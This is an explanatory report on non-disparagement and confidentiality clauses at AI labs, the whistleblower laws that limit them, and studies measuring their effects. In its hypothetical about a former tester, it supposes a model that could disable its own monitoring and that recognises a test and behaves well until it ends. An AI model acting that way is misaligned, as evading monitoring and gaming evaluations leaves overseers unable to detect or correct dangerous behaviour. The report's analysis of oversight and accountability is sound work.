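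OpenAI had a fair reason to treat mutual clauses differently, because cancelling its own promise of silence would have taken that protection away from the former employee. But the exception probably matters more than the number of people it covers would suggest, because senior people have the most power to negotiate a mutual clause and know the most about decisions at the top. OpenAI did not say how many people the exception covered or who they were.

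The form of the release raised a further doubt. Under the original agreement, only a document signed by both parties could change the terms, but OpenAI sent emails, and their wording varied. One recipient quoted a sentence saying that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while another was told that it was releasing him from the non-disparagement clause and from a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff. A company can change its intentions more easily than it can take back a release. Still, OpenAI would have found it very hard to sue a critic after publicly announcing the release, so most former employees who believed the announcement probably had little reason to fear a lawsuit.

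The memo did not change OpenAI's control over share sales, but a month later the company loosened that too. CNBC reported in June that current and former staff would have the same sales limit, that people who had joined competitors could take part, and that OpenAI would not enforce the provision for buying units back at fair market value. Current staff would still come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors wanted to buy.

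That preference mattered in the next large offer. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*, reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank would buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from roughly 400 current and former employees, who held $2 billion that they were eligible to sell. Each current employee could sell up to $10 million. Former employees had the same limit, but OpenAI guaranteed them only $2 million each, so if everyone had sold as much as possible, the whole $400 million shortfall would have fallen on them. Former employees were still treated worse, but unlike under the old system, the cut would depend on how many people sold, and under the published rules OpenAI couldn't use it to single out a critic.

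OpenAI may have kept some smaller means of putting pressure on former employees. It had held "donation rounds" in which current employees could give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit, and the June document did not say whether former employees could take part. Access to these rounds matters more to people who plan to give away much of their money, as many safety researchers do, than to people who plan to spend it. The former OpenAI employee at METR had pledged in 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, and wrote that the company had not allowed a direct donation.

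### Counting who was free to speak

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* called on people not bound by non-disparagement agreements to say so publicly, and supported this call with a public list of former staff. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements. Only five had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them.

The figure of 500 is less reliable than it looks because it comes from a partial list of people who had left, and nobody had counted signatures. The list certainly included people who had not signed. The post first named Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service among those possibly bound, then removed all three when they said they had never signed. It also removed Beth Barnes of METR, who said that OpenAI had recently released her. The five reports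 are also a poor guide to how many people were released, since most did not announce it immediately.

The post's main concern was people whose job was to judge AI labs. Its corrected version still named Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute; Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart; and Charlotte Stix, head of governance at the evaluator Apollo Research. It left open whether any of them had signed. The risk it described was that an evaluator might find a serious flaw in an OpenAI model while bound by a promise, unknown to her employer, not to say anything that would harm OpenAI's reputation. Officials who write rules for AI labs would be in a similar position if the agreement also forbade them to do anything that made the company less valuable.

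Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, objected to that last reading. The post had relied on a sentence in which the employee promises not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers, vendors and investors. Hilton argued that this forbids stealing the company's business relationships, not everything that might reduce its value. The wording supports his reading, since it lists particular relationships and never mentions the company's value. The organizers added his objection to the post and said they were not confident that he was wrong. If he was right, an official could write a costly regulation without breaking the agreement. But the next sentence of the contract separately forbids disparagement, so his argument would hardly help an evaluator who wants to publish criticism.

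Another commenter doubted that the clause would change much in these jobs, because people in policy or evaluation already avoid attacking particular companies so as not to look partisan. The commenter thought they would hardly feel bound by it in their official work, and said several of the posts require them to give up lab equity anyway. Someone replied that such people do sometimes have to speak against a company, and that a hidden personal reason to stay quiet is then serious. The commenter then softened the objection and called it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have used the agreements so widely.

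The reply seems right to me but incomplete. METR's comment suggests a subtler problem than fear of a lawsuit.

The former employee had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, but also wanted a reputation for keeping signed promises so that labs would share confidential information. Evaluators depend on that kind of trust, so they may keep to an agreement even where a court would not enforce it, and even if the lab decides not to sue.

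### The dispute at Google DeepMind

A similar dispute became public at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, in November 2026. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), drawing on a Washington Post investigation, reported that some London employees' contracts bar them from criticizing Google even after they leave. The Post had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The clause's exact wording, any exceptions to it and the number of people it binds remain unknown.

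OpenAI presented its clause when people left, but *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many DeepMind employees had to accept theirs to get the job. Those employees have already signed if they become alarmed later, so they don't have the choice Kokotajlo had about whether to sign. However, Google's shares are publicly traded, so former employees can sell theirs without waiting for a tender offer.

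Google replied that it does not enforce the clause against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. The employees want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too. They say executives' assurances leave them unsure whether they can speak. Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion group about the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Post that even if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

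One public example gives Google's account some support. Neel Nanda signed the *Right to Warn* letter under his own name in June 2024 while working at DeepMind, and AIWI reports that he still leads a team there. But it isn't known whether his contract contains the clause, and the letter criticized AI companies in general, so his example offers little reassurance to a researcher who wants to accuse Google of skipping a particular test.

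Google's concession to new hires makes its position harder to defend. If the company can employ new researchers without the clause, it presumably doesn't need the clause to run the lab. And if it never intends to use the clause against former staff, it would lose little by deleting it. There may be an administrative reason for leaving old contracts alone, but doing so gives the least protection on paper to the people who have been there longest and may know the most. An assurance also depends on the managers who gave it, and staff will still be bound by a lifelong promise after those managers leave.

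DeepMind's notice periods and non-compete terms, which would limit when a departing employee could work for a rival, are also unknown. They could matter as much as the ban on criticism, because a researcher on a long notice period still has an employee's duties while her knowledge goes out of date.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. That was nine days after OpenAI's memo, so the scandal at OpenAI probably prompted the change. Anthropic disclosed it only after people had begun to discuss its agreements. McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so.

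AIWI says in one place that Anthropic promised not to enforce the old agreements, and in another that it promised not to enforce them against employees who raise safety concerns. The narrower promise would cover Ines's skipped test but might not cover a complaint about how the company treats its staff or lobbies governments. It is unknown how much severance pay Anthropic offered in exchange for signing, or whether it ever made vested equity depend on signing.

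Even less is known about Meta and xAI, which makes the Grok models. By January 2026, neither had publicly said whether its silence clauses allow safety-related whistleblowing, and their exit terms are unknown. A person deciding whether to join either company therefore cannot check whether it uses clauses like OpenAI's, though this lack of information is not evidence that it does.

### The whistleblowing policies labs publish

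In January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its whole whistleblowing policy. It put the policy on its website in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and says that employees may report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI has also run an anonymous hotline since April 2024, a month before its exit papers leaked. Employees who called the hotline at that time could still have faced a lifelong ban on criticizing the company when they resigned.

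AIWI found several weaknesses in the policy. The protection against retaliation may be a voluntary promise that an employee could not enforce. The policy doesn't rule out the company using attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers secret, to withhold an investigation's findings. It is also unclear how separate the investigators are from the legal department, human resources and the executives. Ines might follow the procedure exactly and never learn whether anyone looked into the skipped test.

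Anthropic had shared details of its policy by then and committed to publishing it. The Future of Life Institute scored companies on whether they state that silence clauses cannot block safety-related whistleblowing, and gave Anthropic 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7 each, and Meta and xAI 0. So the company with the only fully published policy did not have the clearest statement about silence clauses. That statement is probably more useful to a former employee than a full policy, because most of a whistleblowing policy describes offices and hotlines inside a company she has left.

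The table gives the terms as far as they are public. Where a date appears, the status may have changed since.

| Lab | Clause | Carve-outs | Money tied to it | Current status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lifelong non-disparagement, with secrecy about the terms | US agency proceedings, labor rights, sexual harassment | All vested units; access to tender offers | Dropped in May 2024 and most former staff released; mutual clauses remain. Full whistleblowing policy public | OpenAI; Bloomberg; CNBC; AIWI |
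| Google DeepMind | Ban on criticizing Google, including after leaving, for some London staff; exact wording unknown | Unknown | Unknown | November 2026: gone for new hires, still in older contracts; Google says it does not enforce it against former staff. Notice periods and non-competes unknown | International Business Times; Wilkins |
| Anthropic | Non-disparagement in standard severance agreements; exact wording unknown | Unknown for the old agreements | Severance; amount and any link to equity unknown | Removed from June 2024; not enforced, at least against safety concerns. January 2026: policy details shared, full text promised | AIWI |
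| Meta | Unknown | None public in January 2026 | Unknown | January 2026: full whistleblowing policy not public | AIWI |
| xAI | Unknown | None public in January 2026 | Unknown | January 2026: full whistleblowing policy not public | AIWI |

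## What the law allows a former employee to say

Laws override parts of contracts like OpenAI's, so a former employee can legally say some things she has promised not to say. She has the most protection when she tells a regulator that her old lab broke the law, and the least when she tells the public that the lab is doing something dangerous but legal.

Some whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, which means punishing someone for making a report. Legislators usually wrote these laws with current employees in mind, and several don't mention people who have left. Other laws forbid or void contract terms that would stop someone from making a report. These matter more to Ines, because her old lab can no longer fire her but can sue her for breaking her contract. The constitutional right to free speech gives her little help, since it restrains the government, not private employers.

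### Illegal conduct and dangerous conduct

The most worrying thing Ines knows may not involve anything illegal. A survey cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that many whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions focus on violations of the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws were little use to the *Right to Warn* signatories when they asked for protection in 2024, because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet".

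In 2024 a lab could publish a safety policy and ignore it without breaking any law on AI safety. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so skipping a test that the framework promised is illegal there. But a lab whose framework promises very little can still lawfully run a weak test.

Most whistleblower laws also protect only reports to officials or to the company. This works well when the official can investigate in private and has the power to fix the problem, but few officials have authority over the safety of an AI model. Officials sometimes act only after the public learns of a problem. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements when he revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica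 had used Facebook data. Federal inquiries followed his disclosure.

### The SEC's rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what US companies tell investors, has enforced its rule against silence clauses many times. Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) begins "No person may take any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. A company breaks the rule if it enforces, or threatens to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report. The main exception concerns information that lawyers hold about their clients.

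The rule's broad wording covers private companies and former employees. In the SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), the agency's head of enforcement said that the rule covers severance agreements too. But the rule protects only what a person tells the SEC, and a dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation. Ines could use the rule if her lab had told investors that it ran the test it skipped, since that claim might have misled them about what they were buying.

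The SEC first applied the rule to a company's confidentiality agreements in 2015. KBR, a Houston engineering firm, had asked witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a confidentiality statement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the statement barred them from discussing the interview or its subject without the law department's permission and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. KBR (2015) said it had only meant to protect the integrity and confidentiality of its investigations. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from speaking, but found that the wording alone broke the rule.

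KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings. It added a sentence stating that employees could report possible violations to any government agency without asking or informing the company. It also agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact US employees who had signed the old statement since August 2011. This last step probably mattered more than the fine, because people who had signed would learn that they were free to report.

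Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 people leaving the shoe retailer Foot Locker signed separation agreements to receive severance. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) quotes a clause that let them file charges with the SEC and help its investigations but made them give up any reward for doing so. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases, so the clause removed a strong reason to report. The SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of it.

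Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted it. It agreed not to break the rule again and paid $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). Unlike the KBR order, the Foot Locker order does not require the company to contact the people who signed. Some of them may still believe they could not collect a reward.

A fine of $1,000 per agreement would cost a lab $500,000 for 500 agreements, about a quarter of what Daniel Kokotajlo alone stood to lose by refusing to sign. That would hardly deter a company with billions in revenue. The SEC has sometimes asked for much more, and the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023, according to Compliance Week.

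Regulators may still object to an agreement that has a carve-out. The investment firm Two Sigma included one, but it also required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC objected that this could expose whistleblowers and cost them their severance, the National Law Review reported. An employee who had already complained would have had to lie, refuse to sign or reveal the complaint.

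All of these companies settled. Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) notes that no court has decided whether the wording the SEC objected to impedes whistleblowers. A lab with enough money and a reason to fight could argue that a clause it never enforced impeded no one.

### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, lawyers for anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements with staff. The Washington Post published their letter. The lawyers alleged that the agreements discouraged staff from reporting to the SEC, required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up whistleblower rewards. They wanted the SEC to inspect every agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell current and former staff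 about their rights. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

The complaint looks strongest on rewards, because the SEC later penalized Foot Locker for a term similar to the one in OpenAI's 2024 release. Both companies' agreements let people file charges with federal agencies, but the SEC still penalized Foot Locker.

The SEC has announced no case against OpenAI. Debevoise describes the Foot Locker settlement as the first of its kind since January 2025, so the SEC settled no such case with OpenAI in the 16 months before that settlement. The SEC often closes investigations without announcing them, and outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the complaint, is still examining it or never opened an investigation.

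### Other American limits on silence clauses

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule would suit AI better. Under 10 CFR 50.7(f), no agreement about the terms of employment, including a settlement, may prohibit, restrict or otherwise discourage a worker from giving safety information to the commission or the employer. The commission adopted the rule in 1990 after a settlement had restricted a nuclear worker's testimony. The rule covers any matter the commission regulates, so the worker need not suspect a violation. A similar rule for AI would let Ines report a weak test, but it would not protect her if she told a journalist.

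A standard clause in US federal contracts also bars labs that sell to the government from making employees sign or obey confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting waste, fraud or abuse in the contract to the responsible federal investigators. The lab must tell its current employees that any such terms no longer apply, but it need not tell former ones. A separate statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects contractors' employees who tell certain officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees cannot sign these rights away, but the statute doesn't mention former employees.

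Labor law restricts some severance agreements. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital had offered 11 workers severance in return for promises of confidentiality and non-disparagement. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering severance on such broad terms, because the terms make workers give up their right to act together over working conditions. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly. The withdrawal did not overturn the ruling, but a new Board majority can, as the 2023 Board did with two decisions from 2020.

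Even at its broadest, this doctrine leaves out supervisors and managers, who include many senior researchers. It also protects speech about working conditions much better than speech about products. It would probably protect a statement that the lab is overworking its safety testers, but probably not a statement that its model might help someone build a weapon.

The Speak Out Act of 2022 makes confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable only in disputes over sexual assault or harassment, and only if the person agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. It does not cover statements about AI safety.

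A 2021 California law, often called the Silenced No More Act, goes further. It voids any term in a separation agreement that stops an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and it doesn't limit whom she may tell. The employer must also give her at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The law mainly targets harassment and discrimination, but it also covers other conduct that she reasonably believes is unlawful. If a court counted a false safety statement as an unlawful act "in the workplace", Ines might be able to tell a journalist about it. That reading is plausible, but she would take a serious risk by relying on it.

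The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects Ines from liability under trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This makes it safer for her to get advice, but the Act gives her no similar protection if she discloses the same secret to a reporter.

### Laws written for AI

Under the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53, developers of the most powerful AI models may not adopt or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from making certain reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company who can deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly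 a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ines met this definition while she tested models. A colleague in sales who heard about the skipped test would not meet it, but California's general whistleblower law would still protect them for reporting a legal violation.

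SB 53 does not mention former employees. Ines could argue that the lab was not allowed to make the separation agreement with her because she was still a covered employee when she signed it. The lab could reply that the law protects disclosures by employees and that she made hers after leaving. Her reading fits the law's purpose better, since otherwise a lab could wait until people resigned before silencing them. No court has settled the question.

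New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general labor law, which in some ways protects whistleblowers better than SB 53 does. Section 740 of that law expressly covers former employees and protects reports to a supervisor or public body about violations of law and about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. But the section mainly forbids retaliation and doesn't expressly void silence clauses.

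Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. The state's Whistleblower Act also covers other employers. It protects employees who in good faith tell the government or a superior about a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. It doesn't expressly list former employees, but it counts deliberately interfering with someone's future employment as retaliation, even after she has left the job. That would help Ines if her old lab tried to turn a new employer against her.

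The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would settle the question that SB 53 leaves open by expressly covering former employees and contractors. It would forbid retaliation in the terms of both employment and "post-employment". It would also protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and responsible people inside the company. These reports may concern violations of federal law, security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. The bill would also prevent employers from using contracts to waive these rights.

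In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but find several weaknesses. Their most convincing objection is to the bill's wording about failing to respond appropriately. Ines would have to show both that the danger existed and that the lab's response was inadequate, and the lab could cite almost any response in its defense. Gitau and colleagues would protect reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees does.

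The bill's ban on waivers would stop a lab from using a silence clause to defeat a protected report. But the bill doesn't clearly forbid the lab to put such a clause in a contract, where it could still deter people from reporting. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule and ban terms that discourage reports.

The bill offers reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, but it doesn't mention equity. Ines resigned voluntarily and may have no back pay to double, so she mainly stands to lose her shares. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets people recover lost vested equity, but say the law on unvested equity is unsettled. They also warn that researchers at outside evaluators may have no protection if they report on the labs whose models they test.

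Congress has not passed the bill. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still showed it in a Senate committee in July 2026, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If such a law displaced SB 53's protections without replacing them, researchers in California could have less protection than they do now.

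### Europe and Britain

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers people who report what they learned in a job that has since ended. Since August 2026 it has applied to infringements of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them by methods that reflect the state of the art. A test that breaks no rule in California may be too weak under the Act for a model sold in Europe, so reporting it could count as reporting an infringement.

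Under the Directive, a person can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. She can also go public if she has reported to the authorities and they did not act in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if telling the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. No agreement can waive these rights, and she does not breach a confidentiality clause if she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the infringement. The Directive works through the laws of EU countries, so a researcher who worked in California under a California contract might struggle to use it against her old lab in an American court.

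British law is important for Google DeepMind's staff in London. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. It covers former workers and applies to settlements as well as employment contracts. To be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, or one of a few other kinds of wrongdoing. A danger can qualify even if the company has broken no law.

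She can make the disclosure to her employer, a lawyer or an official regulator on a government list. She can tell the press or public only if she meets stricter conditions. Normally she must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going public must also be reasonable in the circumstances. DeepMind's ban on criticizing Google is void to the extent that it would stop such a disclosure, but the rest of it remains in force.

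The table sets out the main laws for someone in Ines's position.

| Law | Former employees | What they may report | To whom | Contrary contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Covered | Possible securities violations | SEC | Forbidden |
| California SB 53 | Not mentioned | Breaches of SB 53; catastrophic dangers | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company | Forbidden |
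| New York Labor Law 740, alongside the RAISE Act | Covered | Violations of law; substantial and specific public dangers | Public bodies, supervisors | Not expressly void |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, alongside SB 315 | Not expressly listed, but some retaliation after leaving counts | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Government, superiors | Forbids policies against reporting violations to government |
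| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Covered | Federal violations; security failures; poor responses to serious dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, responsible people inside the company | Cannot waive the bill's rights |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Covered | Infringements of the AI Act | The company, authorities; the public under conditions | Cannot waive the Directive's rights |
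| UK Employment Rights Act | Covered | Several kinds of wrongdoing, including dangers to health or safety | Employer, lawyers, listed regulators; others under conditions | Void so far as they block a protected disclosure |

### Three disclosures Ines might make

Suppose Ines worked for a large lab in California and signed both a confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement clause when she left. The lab states in its published safety framework that, before release, it tests every model for the ability to disable its own monitoring. Ines knows that it released a model without running this test.

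The law protects this disclosure best. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Ines can report the skipped test to the attorney general, and she has a good argument that her contract can't stop her. If the lab also told investors that it ran the test, she can go to the SEC, whose rule clearly protects former employees. Her legal protection would be much weaker if she gave the story to a newspaper, unless a court read the Silenced No More Act broadly.

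A former DeepMind researcher in London would have more legal protection for disclosing the same facts. British law protects disclosures about breaches of other countries' laws, so she could report that Google had broken SB 53. If Google and the regulators had ignored her, she might also be able to tell a newspaper, even if her contract forbade it.

Now suppose the lab did run the test, but Ines thinks it was too easy. The model could recognize it as a test and behave well until it was over. The framework promised only "appropriate testing", so the lab has arguably kept its word. The SEC's rule probably doesn't help her, because nobody has clearly misled investors. SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general only if she has reasonable cause to believe the weak test leaves a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. She could probably show this if the model had disabled its monitoring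 in other experiments, but not if she only thought a better test was possible.

New York's law would help Ines more if it applied, because it covers former employees and requires a danger but not a catastrophe. The federal bill would help her less than it seems to, because the lab could call the weak test an appropriate response. If the lab offers the model in Europe, she could tell EU regulators that the lab's testing did not meet the AI Act's standard. They could investigate the lab even if the Directive did not protect her from a lawsuit in California.

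Finally, suppose Ines reveals no facts about any test and writes on social media, "My old lab doesn't take these risks seriously enough. People should be worried." She has probably kept her confidentiality promise, but a non-disparagement clause forbids this kind of post. SB 53 and the SEC's rule don't protect it, because she told the public and not an official. Labor law probably doesn't either, because she isn't writing about working conditions. A court might still refuse to enforce the clause as contrary to public policy, but Ines would find out only after the lab sued her.

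British law would probably not protect the post as it stands either, because a protected disclosure must contain information, not just opinion. The post would have a better chance of protection if Ines named the test and described what the model had done. Those details would also make it more useful to readers, but in California she would then have broken her confidentiality clause as well.

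## Studies that measure the effect of silence clauses

Nobody has measured how much safety knowledge silence clauses keep inside AI labs. There are too few labs to compare, and they differ in too many other ways. The best evidence comes from three American states that limited silence clauses in 2019 and 2020, and from research on non-competes, clauses that forbid workers from joining a competitor.

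The three states acted after the #MeToo movement showed that companies had used silence clauses to hide sexual harassment. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2019, barred employers from making a job, raise or bonus conditional on workers giving up the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. It also covered agreements that people had already signed. New Jersey followed in March 2019 and Illinois in January 2020, but their laws dealt only with discrimination, retaliation and harassment and applied only to new contracts. All three laws left trade secrets protected.

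### Employer reviews before and after the laws

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied what these laws did to reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. They could not simply compare California's ratings before and after its law, because ratings might have changed anyway. Instead they used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group. Here is how it works with invented ratings:

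| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| States with the law, industries where silence clauses are common | 3.60 | 3.58 | −0.02 |
| Other states, same industries | 3.60 | 3.63 | +0.03 |
| States with the law, industries where silence clauses are rarer | 3.40 | 3.48 | +0.08 |
| Other states, same industries | 3.40 | 3.45 | +0.05 |

In the industries where clauses are common, ratings fell by 0.02 stars after the law. But they rose by 0.03 in the other states, and would presumably have risen as much where the law passed if it hadn't. The estimated effect is therefore −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05 stars.

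This estimate could be wrong because California, New Jersey and Illinois passed other workplace reforms at the same time, such as harassment training, which may have made workers happier. In the industries with fewer clauses, ratings rose by 0.03 more in the states with the law than elsewhere. If the other reforms raised ratings equally in all industries, they offset 0.03 of the fall, and the effect of limiting the clauses is −0.05 − 0.03 = −0.08. Economists call this method a triple difference, and Sockin and colleagues preferred it.

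Their main estimate uses about 3.65 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021, with all the other states as the comparison group. They didn't know which reviewers had signed a silence clause, but they had a survey of 33,000 workers that showed how common non-disclosure agreements were in each of 15 industries, from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional services.

After the laws, ratings fell by about 0.16 stars, or 5%, in an industry with average use of the agreements. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.26 stars. The researchers also ran a stricter test, repeating the analysis 500 times as if three randomly chosen states had passed the laws. In about 5% of these runs, the estimated fall was larger than the real one, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, though that possibility is not remote.

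The 5% fall also depends on an extrapolation. No industry came close to having no agreements, so the researchers measured how the effect grew between 41% and 70% coverage and extended the line down to zero. The difference they could observe between construction and professional services was about 0.08 stars. Their simpler comparison between states, limited to industries with many agreements, gave a fall of 0.044 stars, or about 1%. All of these estimates show a fall, but the 5% figure is the largest.

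The reviews also became more negative. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 14.3%, and the share of five-star reviews fell by about 4.7 points. Mentions of harassment, bullying and similar behavior rose by 22%, or about four more reviews in every thousand. Reviewers wrote more about the downsides of their jobs but no more about the upsides. The paper puts the increase at 8%, though its table implies a figure closer to 5% for an industry with average use of the agreements.

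Before the laws, many people who left a negative review withheld their job title, most often in industries where the agreements were common. The laws also cut the share who withheld it by about 3.6 percentage points, against an average of 16%. The drop was larger in reviews that mentioned harassment. At about the time California's law took effect, Glassdoor changed its review form in a way that made it harder for some users to hide their title, but the change affected the comparison groups similarly.

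This result matters for what outsiders learn about safety because readers find a review less useful when they don't know the reviewer's job. If Ines warned anonymously that her lab had skipped a test, readers could not tell whether she had worked on the tests or heard about them from a colleague.

The journal *PNAS* published a revised version of the study in 2026. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), the estimated fall in ratings is now about 6%, and the estimated rise in mentions of harassment is 24%. The fall was concentrated among firms that already had low ratings, which suggests that the clauses had been protecting bad employers more than good ones.

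### Other explanations for the bad reviews

Workplaces might have become worse after the laws, giving people more to complain about. Sockin and colleagues could not see when the events in a review had happened, but they thought this explanation unlikely because a firm that can no longer hide misconduct has more reason to prevent it. An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, supports their view. It found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited the agreements, and that firms filled vacancies faster.

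Rising pay is another possible explanation. All three states raised their minimum wages around the same time, which probably increased pay most in restaurants and shops, where the agreements are less common. If higher pay pushed up ratings there, the resulting gap would wrongly appear in the triple difference as an effect of the silence laws. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers accounted for local earnings. The pandemic is harder to rule out, because it affected industries differently in different states and began about two months after Illinois's law took effect. California's law had been in force for more than a year by then.

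Publicity around the laws accounted for part of their effect. News coverage of non-disclosure agreements in the three states peaked around the time the laws passed. When Sockin and colleagues took this coverage into account, the effect on ratings shrank by 20% and the effect on hidden job titles by 27%. Workers often don't know what the law is, so a legal right that gets no news coverage may free fewer people to speak. News coverage can't explain the whole effect, though. Ratings also fell after reports of Harvey Weinstein's abuses in October 2017, but that drop faded well before the first law took effect.

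### Reports to regulators and the press

Complaints to government agencies are closer than bad reviews to a report that a lab skipped a safety test, but the results for them are less certain. Sockin and colleagues found that sexual harassment charges to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26% after the laws. The rise was 33% for men and 16% for women, though the rise for women was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers had no breakdown of these charges by industry, so they could compare only states.

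They also counted workplace inspections that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carried out in response to complaints. This is the outcome most like a safety report about an AI lab. They estimated a 43% increase, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The increase also came a year late, when workers had new dangers to complain about because of the pandemic.

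In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang studied the same question by comparing individual facilities, and found a significant increase in whistleblower-prompted OSHA inspections in states that restricted non-disclosure agreements. This is some of the best evidence that silence clauses keep physical dangers from a regulator, even though workers could usually have made a confidential complaint.

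The laws seem to have affected the press as well. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) followed 2,293 public companies from 2018 to 2021. After the laws, companies with headquarters in the three states received about 0.24 more business-press articles a quarter than other companies did, an increase of roughly 6% over the average of 3.9. The extra articles were about matters such as lawsuits, crime and corporate responsibility. Coverage of earnings and other financial news did not change, and neither did the number of press releases the companies issued.

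It is less clear that employees supplied the new information. Holstead and colleagues searched the articles for signs that a journalist had spoken to an employee or an anonymous source. The number of such articles rose by 0.015 per company per quarter, or about one extra article per company every 17 years. This is only about 6% of the total increase. The true share is probably higher, because journalists often don't mention their sources, but some of the extra coverage may have come from lawsuits or from reporters' growing interest in misconduct.

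The increase in non-financial news came from companies with many employees. Holstead and colleagues suggest this is because large companies have more trouble working out who talked. The increase also came entirely from companies that already received a lot of press attention.

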